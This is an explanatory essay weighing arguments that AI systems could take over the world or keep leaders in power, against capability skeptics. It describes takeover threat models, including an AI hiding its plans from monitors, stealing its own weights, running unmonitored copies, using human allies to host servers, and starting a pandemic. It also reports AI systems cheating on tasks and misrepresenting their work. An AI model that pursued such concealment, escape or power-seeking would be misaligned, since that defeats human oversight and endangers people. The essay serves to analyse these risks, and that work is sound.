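# Could AI take over the world or keep leaders in power? The capability skeptics and their critics

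## The two questions and the steps each one depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, planning, programming and research. Now that it matches skilled people at some of that work, researchers argue over two questions. The first is whether AI systems could take control of the world for themselves. The second is whether leaders could use AI to seize power, or to keep it after losing public support.

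Takeover-risk researchers study how AI systems or the people using them might seize power, and they think the risk is serious. Capability skeptics doubt that AI will be able to seize or secure power, whatever it or its users want. A person can side with the researchers on one question and the skeptics on the other, for example by fearing that a dictator could use AI to hold power while doubting that an AI could take over itself, or the reverse. Much of the disagreement is about a few steps that both scenarios require, and about words that people use in different senses.

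### Capability, power and control

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task under given conditions. Power is the ability to change the world against the resistance of others. A brilliant prisoner who can design a bridge has plenty of capability but very little power, because she can't leave her cell. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may need a whole day to fetch water. Bob can have drinks shipped from another continent because he draws on the knowledge, trade and communications of an entire society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their skepticism on the same distinction between capability and power.

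Some writers use "power" more loosely. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2025) follows a usage in which power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal, including money and computing technology. In the stricter sense, these are means to power, and they stay useful only as long as other people accept the money and leave the computers running.

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some experts use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, according to *The three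 main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). That is a much higher standard, because a machine could outperform every individual scientist and still be far less capable than all scientists together.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the decisions that matter most, and humans can't take it back. A firm that lets software run its warehouses can still cancel the arrangement, so it has only delegated a job. The closest term in Bales's paper is "disenfranchisement", where humans as a species lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. He distinguishes this from "domination", in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do, and from "incapacitation", in which people lose the means to feed themselves and build decent lives. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if they ate well but had no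 say in anything. Bales also warns that AI systems could gain a good deal of power without humans losing all of theirs, and that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. They can also lose it through disruption, without any AI system gaining it. For example, if faulty software wrecked a country's food distribution, its people would have lost control of something vital even though nobody had taken over.

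In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power, using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. In entrenchment, a sitting leader avoids removal by voters, courts, colleagues or revolt. Both involve what political scientists call the winning coalition, the people whose cooperation a ruler needs to stay in office, such as officers, officials and party leaders. If machines can do these people's work, fewer of them can stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

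### Agents, training and copies

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. For example, an agent asked to find and fix a fault in a program produces a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the agent uses that result to produce the next command, until the fault is gone or the attempt fails. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes agents more briefly as autonomously pursuing goals, though those goals may come entirely from the user. Agents matter to both scenarios because seizing power takes many steps, and a system that only gives advice needs a person to carry out each one.

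The core of such a system is a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. In training, an automatic procedure uses huge amounts of data to adjust these numbers and improve the outputs. Reinforcement learning, a central method, rewards the outputs that the trainers want. Rendall and colleagues point out that this governs what a system does, but why the system does it remains largely unknown. Running the model means applying the finished numbers to new inputs. Training a leading model is slow and costly, but the result is a file, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow. AI systems could therefore come to far outnumber humans. Every copy has the traits that training gave the original, including any secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve the interests of one person or group) that someone has built in.

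### The three steps

For AI systems to take control, or for leaders to take or keep it by means of AI, three things have to happen:

1. Someone builds AI systems with the ability that the job requires.
2. That ability becomes power over people who resist.
3. It does so before others can match it or stop it.

Researchers disagree about how capable AI would have to be to take over the world or keep leaders in power, but it need not be superintelligent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-enabled coups*, focus on systems that surpass top human experts in the fields most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development and cyber offence. Keeping leaders in power might require even less, perhaps just software that sorts messages and recognises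 faces. So even a sound argument that superintelligence is far off does not settle whether the needed ability is also far off. Many who expect superintelligence expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research how to build better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

Turning ability into power is a different problem for an AI system than for a head of state. An AI system starts with no office, police or legal standing, so it would have to work through computer networks, money, machines it can operate, or people it can persuade or pay. A head of state already commands institutions and needs AI to replace or control the people in them, but then depends on the AI systems following orders.

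The "others" who might match or stop the attempt also differ. AI systems would face human institutions, which will have AI of their own. Coup plotters would face rival officers, courts and crowds. A sitting leader is under less time pressure than either and can consolidate power over years. Between states, the usual term is a "decisive strategic advantage", which Amadori and colleagues describe as enough strategic superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

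The failure of any one step is enough to prevent the outcome. The steps are not independent, though, because a large enough surplus of ability would make the other two easier. According to Grace, AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems that were together as capable as a million present-day human civilisations probably could. Most of the argument is about the wide range of capability between these two levels.

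### Who accepts the steps and who doubts them

Joseph Carlsmith and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), are leading proponents of the view that AI systems could take control for themselves. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force for transforming the world. Bales lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2018 Turing Award for computing, among those who take the threat seriously. Davidson and colleagues think leaders could use AI to carry out coups.

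Some skeptics dispute the first step, building the systems. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of runaway self-improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Cal Newport doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Bales quotes Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, calling the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

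Other skeptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, accept that very capable systems may be built but doubt that capability brings enough power. Grace sets out several arguments of this kind, but presents them as gaps in the case for danger and doesn't claim that they can't be filled.

Some skeptics also doubt that a state could keep its lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. Both arguments concern one state's lead over another, so they are weaker objections to a takeover by AI systems, which might disregard the division between the two states.

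Skepticism that AI could keep leaders in power follows the same steps on a smaller scale. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, for example, stress the limits of AI as a tool of authoritarian control. Another argument is that unpopular and insecure rulers, who would most need AI to stay in office, would have trouble getting it built and obeyed.

Existing classifications fit these positions only roughly. Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity could survive into four "survival stories". In the first two, which they call plateaus, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers prevent it or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, extremely powerful AI arrives but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals are benign or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The view that AI will outdo humans at nearly everything and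 still fail to overpower them doesn't obviously fit any one of the four. Part of it belongs with the scientific barriers and part with detection and disabling.

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. One expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and another expects superintelligence to escape human control. The third, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over many human tasks without upending the economic and geopolitical order. Most capability skeptics would be comfortable with this third doctrine. Yet some of its adherents worry about extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation, so someone can doubt that AI will take over and still worry about what leaders could do with it.

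### "Could" and "would"

Whether AI systems could take control is a separate question from whether they would try. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about AI systems that can outsmart humans and also have goals at odds with human interests, which might lead those systems to prefer a world under their own control. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise lists capability separately from goal-directedness, misalignment and power-seeking when it sorts Carlsmith's premises. A capability skeptic denies that AI systems could take control. People who expect AI systems to be benevolent, or to have no lasting goals, deny that the systems would try, and may well think they will be able to.

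Grace has doubts about both ability and motive, but still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She also points out that taking over the world requires enormous effort and resources, so it is a bad plan for nearly any goal unless a system could do it easily. Evidence about ability therefore has some bearing on motive too.

A leader's motive is easier to explain than an AI's, since people have always wanted power, so the case for leaders depends on whether the AI serves them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), assume an AGI able to dominate humanity and describe two dangers. The AGI may take control itself if its goals conflict with ours, or its controllers may use it to dominate everyone else if it does what they intend. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers mean them to have, reduces the first danger but not the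 second. Well-founded doubts about the AGI's ability would count against both.

### Extinction, one country and the world

An AI takeover need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people much freedom in private life. They count only the first three as existential risks, though a loss of control that humans could not reverse would still be an AI takeover. Two researchers who expect the same future can therefore give different probabilities of disaster.

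A takeover also does not have to be sudden. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as AI displaces people from the economy, culture and the state. Bales uses the word "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power, but the result is the same if the slow process ends in AI control that humans cannot undo. The slow process does give people far longer to notice and respond.

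A leader who wants to cancel elections has to overcome domestic opponents but, unlike someone trying to take over the world, doesn't have to defeat foreign armies. An entrenched ruler of a middling state also changes little for people elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues concentrate on the national case, but they think a coup in the country that leads in AI could be a first step towards world domination. Whether world domination would follow depends on how large that country's advantage over its rivals is, and Fearon's doubts apply to this step.

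Human and AI takeovers can also be hard to tell apart. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader imagines a coup leader who believes he is in charge, while the AI systems that put him in power keep him there only because he is useful in international politics. The systems are almost certain to prevail in the end. The reader asks whether this is a human takeover or an AI one. If neither he nor anyone else could take control back from the systems, it is an AI takeover with a human figurehead.

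## The case that AI systems could take control of the world

Arguments that AI systems could take control differ mainly in how much ability they assume. Some assume a machine that can outthink all of humanity, while others assume an enormous number of systems, each about as able as a skilled office worker. The less ability an argument assumes, the more it has to rely on other assumptions, usually that the systems would act together or that people would let them take control.

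### Bostrom's six abilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers which skills a system would need to take over the world, since an AI could be brilliant at some things and poor at others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, lists six:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
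- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else

Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A program that could outwit any single security expert would not qualify if the world's experts, with their own software, could together keep it out.

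A system doesn't need all six abilities at the start, because it can use one to get another. One that excelled at AI research, for example, could give itself the social skills it lacked. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* consider whether intelligence amplification matters more than the rest, and one points out that even it has substitutes. A very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and a rich one with ordinary social skills could probably do the same. So skeptics can't rule out a takeover just by showing that AI will stay weak in one of the six.

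Bostrom's scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an early system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. In the second phase, recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of the work of improving itself and perhaps gains any superpowers it still lacks. Third, it prepares in secret, behaving well while it makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. By the time people have a reason to resist, the AI is already more capable than they are. The scenario depends most on the second phase, which produces the superpowers, so anyone who doubts it has little reason to accept the last two in this form.

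Bostrom also argues that an agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with just human-level intelligence, if it were patient, united and careful about existential risks. In his account, an agent needs the superpowers to overcome resistance.

The argument draws on a comparison with evolution. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a slightly larger set of mental functions than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks why it couldn't be as an elephant does to a mouse. His objection shows that power does not rise steadily with brainpower, but it leaves open whether there is another jump in power above the human level, like the one our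 ancestors made.

### Ordinary ability in great numbers

Holden Karnofsky accepts Bostrom's reasoning but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that the systems, for whatever reason, work together to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they would succeed.

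He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Eventually their "virtual economy" might be at least as large as the human one.

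Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by switching computers off, but he expects companies to have put AI to work throughout the economy by then, with some of it operating robots and weapons. He thinks the systems would also look for places where nobody could shut them down. A human ally, recruited with promises or threats, might be the legal owner of a building full of servers that looked to the authorities like an ordinary business. Once the site was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

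Until then the systems would mostly behave. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the brink of revolution, which avoids hopeless uprisings until it sees a real chance of winning. He argues that warning signs might not help, because civil wars have them too and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly.

Keeping the number of AI systems small would not necessarily prevent a takeover. If most of the world's computers were not running human-level AI, a single escaped system would have plenty of spare capacity to use and few competitors for it. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as full of dry tinder waiting for a spark.

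Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes that the systems coordinate. Many people expect rival AI systems to check one another, and he replies that this won't help if the systems share goals that conflict with ours. That is true, but his conclusion then depends heavily on the assumption that they share such goals. Millions of agents would have to keep a plot secret from the people who monitor them, and no human conspiracy of that size has had to survive such scrutiny. Copies of one model do have an advantage over human conspirators, because they have the same traits and might respond to an opportunity in the same way without communicating. Separately trained systems from different companies would lack that advantage.

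Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) also makes its case without superintelligence, and it doesn't assume a huge population of AIs either. The essay assumes a hostile goal, rules out recursive self-improvement and radically new technology, and makes the system no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Its example is a Google whose employees could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster. Such an entity, it argues, could threaten humanity if it had enough time. The threat also depends on the system's surroundings. It could do very little in the Amazon jungle or seventeenth-century London, because it needs a society that rents computers to strangers and does much of its business online.

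### How many copies?

A rough calculation for present-day language models gives a much smaller number of copies than Karnofsky's several hundred million. These models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A "dense" model uses every parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) to process each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. This matches Nintil's figure of 350 billion operations per token for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

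During training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work again. That makes 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training set of D tokens. The number of tokens that the same computing power could generate afterwards is:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion.

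Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens. The amount of computation used in training would be enough to generate 45 trillion tokens of output. A copy that runs continuously at 10 tokens a second generates about 315 million a year, so about 140,000 copies would produce 45 trillion in a year. If the original training took three months, the same machines could run about 570,000 copies at once. If each copy ran faster, the machines could run fewer of them, but the total output would be the same.

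Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain, and adjusted them for a system that arrives around 2036. He assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years of work by one copy.

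That is about 2,200 times the result for the dense model. To get his result from the formula above, at 10 tokens a second, the system would need 5 trillion parameters and about 33 quadrillion tokens of training data. So the whole difference comes from how much more computation he expects training to need than running the model. His assumption has some basis, since reinforcement learning can add a lot of computation to training without increasing the computation needed to run the finished model. But his figure describes a hypothetical future system, not the number of copies that today's developers could run.

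Both calculations leave out memory. Nintil points out that GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, while the 1,024 chips that supposedly trained it had at most 32 gigabytes each, so together they could hold only about 90 copies. Memory is a real constraint, but 90 is too low a count of workers because one loaded copy can handle many separate tasks at once, with some extra memory for each. The true number depends on the hardware and lies between the two extremes.

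A population of 140,000 copies is about the size of a very large company. Google had more than 100,000 employees when Nintil wrote, and it still obeyed court orders. More copies can do more work, but they don't add abilities that every copy lacks. If one copy can't get past a defence, a thousand others may fail for the same reason because they share its blind spots. The copies also run on chips that someone else owns, powers and can inspect. To take over, they would have to cooperate on a long plan without their owners noticing, and gain something that humans couldn't switch off.

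Researchers disagree about how easily copies of an AI model could escape. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread through the internet as computer viruses do now. Nintil doubts that an advanced model could do this at first, because it would be too large for ordinary computers and only a few well-defended companies own suitable data centres. Reviewers of Nintil's essay replied that models can run across scattered machines. One cited a simulation in which training over the internet was 1.3 to 3.5 times slower, and slowest when the machines were spread across eight cities on three continents. Those machines had specialised chips, though, so the simulation is weak evidence about escape into home computers. An escaped model would probably need space in a data centre, so its chances would depend heavily on how well a few companies guard theirs.

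### An opponent smarter than humanity

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most confident version of the case. Kraus (2025) sets out the book's premises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare. The first is that someone will build superintelligence, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics prevents it. The second is that its makers won't be able to choose its goals, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read ordinary software. The last two are that those goals will give it little reason to keep humans around, and that humanity will lose a conflict with it.

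Only the first and last of these claims are about ability. For the last, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a chip flip far faster than neurons fire. It could also hold more in memory and copy itself within minutes. Above all, it could use science that humans haven't discovered yet. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

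Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" in its stronger sense, for a system that is smarter than humanity collectively. If such a system existed and had ways to act in the world, it could probably take control. However, Sable, the AI in the story that fills three chapters of their book, starts out superhuman but well short of full superintelligence. At that stage, it gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after doing all this, and then invents microscopic factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

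The steps that humans might have stopped therefore come early, when Sable's advantage is smallest, and Kraus concentrates on these. Researchers could become alarmed when Sable begins thinking in a language they can't interpret. Better security at AI companies could prevent the theft, and better security at laboratories could prevent the pandemic. Cheap AI models could read through Sable's messages and memory for signs of a plot. Even without these defences, he thinks it is unclear how fast a moderately superhuman system could develop new weapons.

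Kraus also objects that the scenario doesn't let the rest of the world adapt to advanced AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies that notice its cyberattacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. Kraus adds that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another. Kraus answers that alignment could prevent widespread collusion without being perfect. He concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't established that a misaligned AI would win, though he also thinks it is too early to conclude that the skeptics are right.

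### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky had an answer to objections of this kind long before the book. He called it "Vingean uncertainty", after the writer Vernor Vinge, and Nintil discusses it. Someone playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's leading players, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, we might know that a superintelligence would defeat us without knowing how. Sable's plan may have holes, but a real superintelligence would come up with a better one than two human authors could.

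This argument works as a reply to people who demand a detailed plan before they will worry, because a failure to imagine how something could happen is weak evidence that it can't. Rendall and colleagues give a similar reply to James Fearon, who doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. They note that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

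But people are confident in AlphaGo because it repeatedly beat strong players at a game with fixed rules and an even start. No AI system has a record of taking over the world, and the start would be far from even, because humans would own the chips, the power stations and the armies. AlphaGo would lose to a decent amateur who began with enough extra stones. If "stronger" only means "more likely to win", the argument assumes its conclusion. Otherwise, anyone who calls the AI the stronger player has to show that its greater intellect outweighs its worse position, which Kraus disputes.

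Nintil adds that an AI's strategy may be predictable even if its individual moves are not. A person in the tenth century could not have foreseen air conditioning, because it depends on physics nobody knew then. We now know much more about physics and can work out roughly what a hostile AI would have to do. It would need to acquire resources, protect itself and get people or robots to act for it. Defenders can make these things harder without predicting the details, just as a bank can require two signatures on large payments without foreseeing every fraud.

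Nintil makes an exception for software. The Pegasus spyware, for instance, got into phones through an old image format that few people would have thought dangerous. Code behaves predictably, so an attacker can search it for unexpected behavior and rehearse the attack. Societies are much less predictable, and Nintil doubts that any system could set off a civil war through a long chain of carefully arranged accidents. That doubt seems right for elaborate schemes, but a takeover might not require one.

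The AlphaGo argument is more convincing the larger the gap in ability between the AI and humanity. If a system surpassed all of humanity together and already had access to much of the world's infrastructure, it would be sensible to expect humanity to lose, even without knowing how. But nobody knows whether Sable, on its first day, would be stronger than humanity.

### Control that people hand over

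Humans could also lose control without losing a fight. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how, starting with two reasons that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper gives this dependence more weight than deliberate steering, and notes that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

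AI could remove the dependence of companies and governments on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so money mostly circulates from people to people. If AI systems do most of the work, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. States could change in a similar way. The paper compares them to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments don't need their citizens' taxes and so can give them less attention.

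AI could come to run a country without anyone deciding that it should, because each decision to hand over more control can make sense to the person who makes it. A shipping company that lets AI choose its routes and suppliers may undercut rivals that wait for a manager's approval, so the rivals have to follow or go out of business. A defence ministry may hand decisions to AI because it fears another country's military that already has.

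Repairing the damage in one part of society can make it worse in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect living standards, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit winning over politicians and the public.

A gradual loss of control requires less capability than a seizure of power because the systems do not have to overpower anyone. Systems that seize power must hide their plans, survive discovery and defeat people trying to stop them. People can lose control gradually if AI just does ordinary jobs well and cheaply. This requires no plot or sudden leap in ability, and it can happen even if every system does exactly what its user asks. People provide the servers, the money and the legal authority themselves.

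This route requires less extreme ability from AI, but across a much wider range of jobs, because the AI has to be useful nearly everywhere. As long as only humans can keep the electricity on or staff the police, those humans can refuse to work, and others have to take their demands into account.

It is harder to explain why people couldn't take control back. Suppose AI systems run a city's water supply for 20 years and the last engineers who understood it retire. Switching the systems off would then leave the city without water. The city could train new engineers over several years if its people could still make that decision and carry it out. The change becomes irreversible only when people have lost the collective ability to decide. To explain how that could happen, Kulveit and colleagues rely on people losing control of culture and politics at the same time as the economy.

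If people lost control to AI gradually, they would have time to react, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single culprit and no single defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies an assumption they share, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would hurt many of the customers who pay for AI, and the unemployed would still have votes for much of the process. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing by serving AI operations instead of people, but it would first have to get through the years in which people could still vote to slow it down.

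People could be richer than today and merely lose their say in decisions, or AI systems could outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. Either outcome would become an AI takeover only when the few human owners still giving orders could no longer change course either.

### A scenario that joins the two routes

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, combines a gradual handover with a sudden seizure. In the ending called "Race", an AI system named Agent-4 has developed goals of its own and builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve them. Officials and companies give Agent-5 more and more authority because it is so useful. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the scenario compares losing Agent-5 to having to work without a laptop while also losing your best friend. Once the AI systems can manage without people, they kill almost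 everyone. Afterwards they keep bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, who sit in office-like spaces and approve of whatever the AI does.

Combining the two routes avoids some of the difficulties of each. A sudden seizure is hardest at the start, when the AI owns nothing and people can turn it off. In *AI 2027*, people remove that difficulty by putting the AI in charge of things. A gradual loss of control is hardest to complete, because people might notice and reverse it, but in this scenario the AI can use force before they do. Amadori and colleagues quote David Dalrymple, whose estimates fit the same pattern. He put an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological dependence, one to five years away, and human extinction 10 to 20 years away.

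Unlike the systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe, Agent-5 still has the difficult task of concealing its goals throughout the handover from people who have every reason to check and may have other AI systems to help them. Waiting for more authority would also risk discovery or replacement, but if it struck early, people could still switch it off. Rendall and colleagues argue that humans could stop a hostile AI only before it reached superintelligence, so both sides might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

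## Doubts that superintelligence will be built

Most scenarios in which AI systems take control require systems much more capable than today's. Many capability skeptics think nobody will build such systems, but for different reasons. Some think superintelligence is impossible, some think the industry's current method won't produce it, and others think it will take far longer than AI companies expect. The evidence that matters depends on the reason, since a year of rapid progress is evidence against the view that superintelligence is far off but can't refute a proof that it is impossible.

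The current method is the large language model (LLM), which developers train to predict text and then train further, often with reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks.

### Arguments that it is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers can't reproduce the brain because it is a complex system, which mathematics can't model well enough. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. From this, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that people can recognise truths that a given machine cannot prove. A reader of Cal Newport's blog infers that machines will always need human help and that superintelligence therefore can't exist.

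Both arguments set too high a standard. Chess programs beat the world champion without reproducing a champion's brain. Human mathematicians also leave plenty of statements undecided, and Gödel's proof gives no reason to think people have an advantage at hacking, strategy or weapons research. Newport's reader allows that machines might come to make fewer mistakes than people in most fields, but doesn't count that as superintelligence. Such machines would still worry takeover-risk researchers.

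### Arguments that language models are a dead end

Newport himself makes the more cautious claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He argues this in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a response to several Anthropic employees who wrote publicly in September 2026 that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. If superintelligence is possible, he thinks many key innovations are still missing, and simply making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". In his view, companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will produce the missing innovations themselves, an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He still expects reckless experiments to cause harm, and cites the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

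Newport is right that nobody has a blueprint for superintelligence, but most of what today's models can do also came from training, without anyone designing or programming it. The lack of a design is therefore weaker evidence against superintelligence than it would be against a new kind of reactor. Newport's essay also doesn't name the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell whether researchers are getting closer to them.

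In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI systems need a "world model", which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can compare them and plan. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn such a model from it.

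In 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to doubt language models. They generate answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer irreversibly wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays right is:

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. Yet in one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. The calculation is correct if errors are permanent, but many can be reversed. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, see it fail and fix it.

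Gary Marcus mainly doubts that language models can become reliable. He argues that they cope badly with situations unlike their training data and favours combining them with explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was AGI. Even researchers who expect rapid progress report some of the failures he complains about. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

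Riemer and Peter (2026) object in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a language model can't make itself smarter because its parameters are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They also deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

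Intelligence has no single scale, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat it as one number, but a machine could still become better than people at each of the tasks that matter. Fixed parameters don't prevent self-improvement either, because a model can write the code and produce the data that train its successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models already help in this way, but point out that people start and direct the process. Fixed parameters don't determine how much longer people will need to do so, which depends on how quickly that work is automated.

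### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as happens in many scenarios. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. Just before the 18-month mark, intelligence is already 1,000 times its starting level, and at that mark the curve becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks that a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, and that brief bursts of fast growth don't provide it. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

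His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to spend far more on research to keep up that pace. AI researchers would also be left with the harder ideas.

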